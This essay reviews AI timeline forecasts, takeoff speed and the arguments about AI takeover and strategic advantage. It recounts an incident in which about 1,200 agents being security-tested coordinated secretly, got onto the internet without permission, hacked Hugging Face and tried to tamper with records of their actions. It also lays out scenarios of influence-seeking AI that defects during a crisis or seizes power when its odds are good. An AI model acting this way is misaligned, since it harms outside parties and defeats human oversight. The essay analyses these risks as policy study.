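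In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. Both revisions concern their estimate of the speed-up from partly automated research, which they had cut in 2025 and which looked much too low a year later.

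They then estimated the date of fully automated research by extrapolating three trends. The recent improvement in research taste gives the second half of 2027, the speed-up reported by staff gives mid-2028, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Among the runs of their model that matched the METR estimate, the median was February 2027. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

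Most of these methods rely on information about a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. If the true figure is near the low end, there was little acceleration for the earlier model to explain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings before having second thoughts. One problem is that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew at twice the usual rate, that alone would make progress about 1.24 times as fast.

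In informal polls, Anthropic's researchers reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli shows that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their computing power to keep the latest AI rather than go back to an older model. That implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 10–12% faster.

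Tadepalli also mentions that Google DeepMind's public models have caught up, although people thought its internal models were weaker. Catching up should have been difficult if better internal AI were now the main source of progress.

These objections are strong enough that the 1.7 shouldn't be treated as a measurement. But they don't show that the forecasts of 2025 were right, because Tadepalli also thinks the true effect is above 10–12%, and test scores have exceeded most forecasts, whatever the cause.

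Two revisions to the same forecast, a year apart, moved the expected date by years in opposite directions. In December 2025, Lifland's personal timeline had its midpoint in mid-2032, with a 10% chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085. The new forecast falls within that range, near its early end, so a reader who had planned around the range would have been better prepared than one who remembered only the midpoint.

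Forecasts made by other methods have been no steadier. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. In 2020 Cotra compared the computing power needed to train AI with that of the brain and got a median of 2050. Davidson's similar model first gave 2040, and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone. The AI Futures Project thinks the brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, but that judgment is premature because human-level AI hasn't arrived yet.

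### How fast it will go afterwards

Forecasts of the speed of AI progress after full automation have no track record. In December 2025, Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate a 26% chance that AI would go from doing all coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance that it would take less than three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model left out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo thought the model was the best available but trusted its takeoff speeds even less than its dates.

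In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats how soon AI research will be automated and how fast progress would be afterwards as separate questions. He finds METR's report strong evidence that full automation is close, and moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, since it suggests that each improvement in AI adds more to research than he had thought. Tadepalli points out that the report covers only AI research, so it can't show whether an AI that excels at this research would soon excel in fields where data is slow to collect.

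Researchers who work on AI are divided in much the same way. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics (five of them PhD students), and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research, but their predictions diverged after that point. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. One company researcher compared self-improving AI to an event horizon, beyond which it is impossible to see.

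Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the interviewers had invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", so the sample probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously. The interviews also took place before most of the AI progress of 2026.

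Seventeen participants expected companies to keep more and more of their best coding and research systems for internal use. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release systems that could substantially speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such systems internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. If the ten are right, outside forecasters will be unable to observe the most important systems when their forecasts matter most.

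Christiano has changed his mind more than most about how much time is left. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause. His case for a slow takeoff always allowed for very fast growth eventually, but only after the world economy had doubled over four years. That doubling hasn't happened, so if AI transforms the world as soon as he now fears, the takeoff will probably count as fast by his own test.

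## How far the case for risk depends on the two premises

Before he came to expect a fast takeoff, Christiano spent years predicting a gradual one and still thought there was a serious danger of people losing control to AI. So at least one influential version of the risk argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. It matters a great deal whether the other versions do, because nobody can reliably predict how fast AI will improve. It matters just as much how large an advantage they require, because AI's lead over people is so far very uneven.

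### The end point and the path

Yudkowsky and Soares think people can predict where AI development ends without knowing how it gets there. Someone watching a beginner play a strong chess program can predict that the program will win without knowing which moves it will make. Likewise, they think humans will lose if they build something far more intelligent than themselves whose goals conflict with their own, even if nobody knows which abilities AI will gain first or when. On this view, the speed of takeoff affects only when the disaster happens.

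One objection is that knowing an end point usually means knowing something about what comes before it. A forecast of the climate in 2100 implies something about the climate in 2040, even if it implies nothing about next Tuesday's weather. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month. If a theory of AI predicts a disaster but nothing about the years before it, the theory could still be true, but it is hard to test because no event in those years can count against it.

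The chess prediction is also reliable for reasons that don't carry over to AI. People have seen thousands of games between strong programs and weaker players, but no contest between humanity and a superintelligence. Both sides in chess start with the same pieces, whereas what humanity and a superintelligence would each start with depends on how AI develops. By then AI might run most of the economy or very little of it, and people might understand its goals well or not at all. People might also decide not to build a superintelligence. So Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the speed premise, but they need the advantage premise in its strongest form. They also have to assume that people won't use whatever time they get to solve the problem of AI's goals.

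### Being better at one or two things

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI may not have to be better than humans at everything to gain a decisive advantage. They think being much better in one or two respects might be enough, because small advantages can compound very quickly.

Whether an AI's advantage gives it power depends on what the AI is better at. AI's proofs of famous conjectures have brought it no power. An advantage compounds when it helps a system get more of what it needs for the next step, such as money, computers to run on, or people willing to help. Skill at breaking into computers is the most obvious candidate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes a real case from 2026, involving about 1,200 AI agents inside OpenAI that were supposed to work on security tests in isolation from each other.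 They coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The paper warns that more capable systems might keep running outside their developer's computers, in networks that are hard to contain.

The agents managed this without being much better than people at forecasting or persuasion, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But people found out, and investigators from two outside organisations examined what the agents had done. Getting into a computer is much easier than keeping control of it once its owners know and can shut it down. An AI that is superior in only one field could therefore start a loss of control, but it is much less clear that it could complete one.

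### Risk in a gradual takeoff

Christiano has described two ways AI could end badly without any sudden jump. In the first, AI gets very good at improving whatever people can measure, and these measures gradually replace the goals people care about. A police force might use it to reduce the number of reported crimes rather than the number of crimes. If the same thing happens throughout the economy, the figures keep improving while people have less and less say in what happens. In the second, some AI systems come to seek influence and behave well as long as that gains them more. People give these systems more and more work and eventually can't manage without them. Then, perhaps during a war or another crisis, many of the systems stop cooperating at about the same time.

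When Kokotajlo wrote his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he thought some version of the second scenario was the most plausible way for things to go wrong. In the comments he compared it to a coup, in which powerful AI systems decide it is time to form their own coalition. For a coup, having many systems in the right positions may matter more than having one extraordinarily clever system.

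Many AI systems could work at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, although the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that the AI is as good as an expert and costs no more to run than today's systems. A modest advantage for each system could therefore add up to a very large combined advantage.

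Even so, AI may gain little control by working if its owners keep the money. Grace suggests that a system writing advertisements might slip in something that serves its own ends as well as the client's, but this would bring it only a little influence. She also doubts that many goals would make a takeover worth attempting. She gives the example of her own wish for some good romance. Ruling the universe would presumably help with that, but it would take so many resources and be so difficult that she never considers it.

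The same could be true of AI whose advantage is modest. Suppose a system can get 10% of what it wants by doing its job, all of it by seizing power, and none of it if it tries to seize power and fails. It should try only if its chance of success is above 10%. This protects people while the chance is low, but the chance may keep rising in a gradual takeoff. A commenter on Grace's essay points out that AI may also be held back by not caring about the distant future, and that faster progress could undermine this protection. A system that cares only about the next year has little reason to begin a conquest that takes thirty years, but it might begin one that takes six months.

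Grace concluded in 2022 that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely. The gradual route still justifies that much concern, even if takeoff is slow and no machine is brilliant. But it requires people to keep giving AI more authority for years without taking any of it back.

### What a slower path gives people

*Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) argues that if takeoff is slow, many of the problems will appear first in AI systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. If takeoff is fast, the danger will never look much more obvious than it does today, so the people who are already worried will have to do most of the research. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, OpenAI's strategy assumes that it is safest for human-level AI to arrive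 soon and then improve gradually.

People can learn from early failures like the Hugging Face incident, but they may not learn enough. In 2021 Yudkowsky pointed out that Covid spread in fairly predictable waves, yet governments let regulators work at their usual pace and didn't rush to build more vaccine factories. Developers could also wrongly conclude that an AI system has good values because it stopped doing things they object to, when it had only learned which actions they can detect.

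In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen says he dislikes the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff partly because people attach other assumptions to them, such as that a slow takeoff means people have recognized the danger or that the technical problem is easier. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is about how fast the economy doubles, and an economy can double in four years while everyone is too focused on making money to worry about the danger.

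In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give an answer that is meant to work at any speed of takeoff. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so society can concentrate on controlling deployment. An AI system can't remove many of the limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits are outside the system. For example, if a bank requires two employees to sign for large transfers, AI can't get round the rule by becoming better at mathematics. They think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that such control doesn't even seem particularly hard.

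This is persuasive for hospitals and banks, which can take their time, but less so for an AI laboratory, which can put a new system to work on its successor at once. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were only being tested at the time. If the external limits are software, a system that is very good at finding security flaws may be able to remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly, so even their case depends somewhat on speed.

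### How speed turns a small lead into a large one

Speed also affects the balance between rival companies and countries. If AI research moves at ten times its ordinary pace, a six-month lag equals five years of ordinary progress, and at a hundred times the pace it equals fifty years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

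A decisive strategic advantage is possible in a gradual takeoff too. Sotala discussed this in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016). Kokotajlo tried to quantify it in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He argued that at several points in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about four months to three years should be worth as much as a thirty-year lead was then. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that some AI project would get a decisive advantage this way.

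By his own standard, a six-month lead is enough only if progress is at least sixty times as fast as usual. If progress is ten times as fast, the lead equals five years of progress at the usual speed, and a five-year lead has rarely been enough to conquer anyone of similar size.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later identified a bigger problem. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if each project has to make all its discoveries itself, the leader's lead in ideas grows but its lead in time stays the same. If most discoveries are public, everyone speeds up together and the lead in time shrinks. For example, if the leader has secret ideas worth six months of ordinary progress, rivals moving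 at ten times the ordinary pace can catch up in about 18 days.

The leader therefore has to produce a large share of the progress itself and keep it secret. Kokotajlo guessed that 30% of the strategically important research would probably be enough for a single company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also reported, with surprise, that Christiano found a decisive advantage plausible for a major country, though not for a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight the US government if it could gain control of the government through lobbying and activism.

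*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth is faster than exponential, the ratio of the leader's capability to a rival's can grow even if both follow the same path. Suppose a project's capability is 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of years until the formula reaches infinity (no real project would get there), and a rival is six months behind. When the leader's *T* is 5, the rival's is 5.5, so the leader is 10% more capable. When the leader's *T* falls to 0.5, it is twice as capable as the rival, and at 0.1 it is six times as capable. If capability instead doubled every year, the leader would always be 41% ahead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies the same reasoning to economies and suggests that a country could get a decisive advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms.

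### Rivals who catch up or strike first

Technological leads have usually eroded. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which summarises a RAND report, cites British machinery and American semiconductors as examples, though it warns that two countries with equally good AI could still have very different economic results. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the United States hasn't gained a lasting lead in capability over China, despite having about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracting $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

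It is unclear whether ideas would still spread fast enough if research sped up. In comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one person argues that stopping them from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort. Another replies that people leak and spy at human speed, so if a country's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, others wouldn't learn its secrets a hundred times faster. A secret that took four months to leak would then be out of date by 33 years of progress at the normal pace. If technology advanced only ten times faster, the gap would be just over three years, and the secret would still be well worth stealing. Past leads are therefore a reasonable guide to what would happen in a mild speed-up, but a poor one if the speed-up is extreme.

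Nuclear weapons make it harder to turn a lead in AI into control. Rodriguez, introducing a podcast on the subject, notes that nobody can test a first strike against the real target, so an attacker could hardly ever be confident that it would work. If a country had 400 warheads and an attack destroyed 95% of them, it would have 20 left. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that a country that expected to be overtaken might first turn to sabotage or even missile strikes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that analysts since Thucydides have considered shifts in power a cause of war. Uncertainty about the speed of takeoff is itself a danger, because a government that can't tell whether its rival is about to get one year ahead or fifty may attack while it still can.

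A decisive lead for one country would threaten everyone else even if the country's AI did exactly as it was told, so it is a separate danger from a takeover by AI. The two are linked because a government that thinks a few months could be decisive has a strong reason to skip safety checks, and the AI it hurries into use might not do as it is told.

### Planning without knowing the speed

Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up, without an intelligence explosion, could be dangerous. He expects AI to speed up the processes that create risks more than the ones that reduce them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

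The same paper calculates how soon progress could speed up tenfold once AI takes over all the research. It assumes that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and that, based on average estimates of the returns to research, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and the estimates are uncertain enough that progress might slow instead.

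People use this uncertainty to argue for different policies. One argument is for preparing early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that if progress is very fast, institutions won't have time for long deliberation or for trial and error. The paper with the 17-month calculation, published in September 2026, makes a similar case. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They want governments to do three things:

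1. Find out how much AI research AI is doing. Besides requiring reports, governments could place independent auditors inside AI companies, much as American nuclear power stations have resident inspectors.
2. Develop ways to steer and slow an intelligence explosion. These could include limits on how much AI may improve in a given period, isolated networks for AI that does research, and a way to pause particular work in a data centre. Countries could also share reports of incidents and run war games.
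3. Prepare society to adapt. Governments could write emergency plans, pay for better defences against engineered diseases, and give citizens' groups AI tools for detecting and challenging abuses of power.

Most of this is preparation in case evidence of danger appears. The authors also warn that a government with the power to slow AI research could abuse it by slowing every company except its favourite.

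Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different conclusion from uncertainty about the future. They favor resilience, the ability to respond quickly to unforeseen harms, over trying to predict or prevent every harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be ordinary technology. For example, allowing only a few companies to build advanced AI would concentrate power in them.

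People who disagree about the probability of a disaster can still agree on some measures to prevent it. As a toy example, suppose the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units and a measure would halve its probability. Someone who thinks the probability is 2% expects the measure to save 10 units, while someone who thinks it is 20% expects it to save 100. Both should accept the measure if it costs 5 units, but only the second should accept it if it costs 50.

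Both sides want better measurement, which is one of the cheap steps. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their leaderboard of AI agents into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. The two sides disagree more about what has to be in place before the warning comes. Resilience works well if the first serious failure is recoverable. But legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and a fast takeoff might leave only months.

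### Which combinations leave the argument standing

The argument that there is a risk of AI takeover also depends on some AI systems having harmful goals of their own, however much advantage greater intelligence gives and however fast takeoff is. The table assumes that some do.

| AI's advantage over people | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Large enough to defeat united resistance | Stands, and people have little time to correct mistakes | Stands, unless people use the time to fix AI's goals or to stop building it |
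| Modest but lasting | Weakened: a sudden attack would probably fail, but AI could spread faster than institutions adapt | Weakened further: AI gains control only if people let it keep money or authority |
| Very small in the skills that bring power | Little support, though people could still misuse AI | No support |

If AI has a large advantage (the top row), the argument holds in both columns, so not knowing the speed doesn't remove the risk. Speed matters most in the middle row, where the outcome depends on whether people can take back authority from AI faster than they give it away. A slow takeoff could also begin in the middle row and end in the top one, if AI starts with a modest advantage and keeps improving. In that case, protections that work against a modest advantage would only delay the danger.
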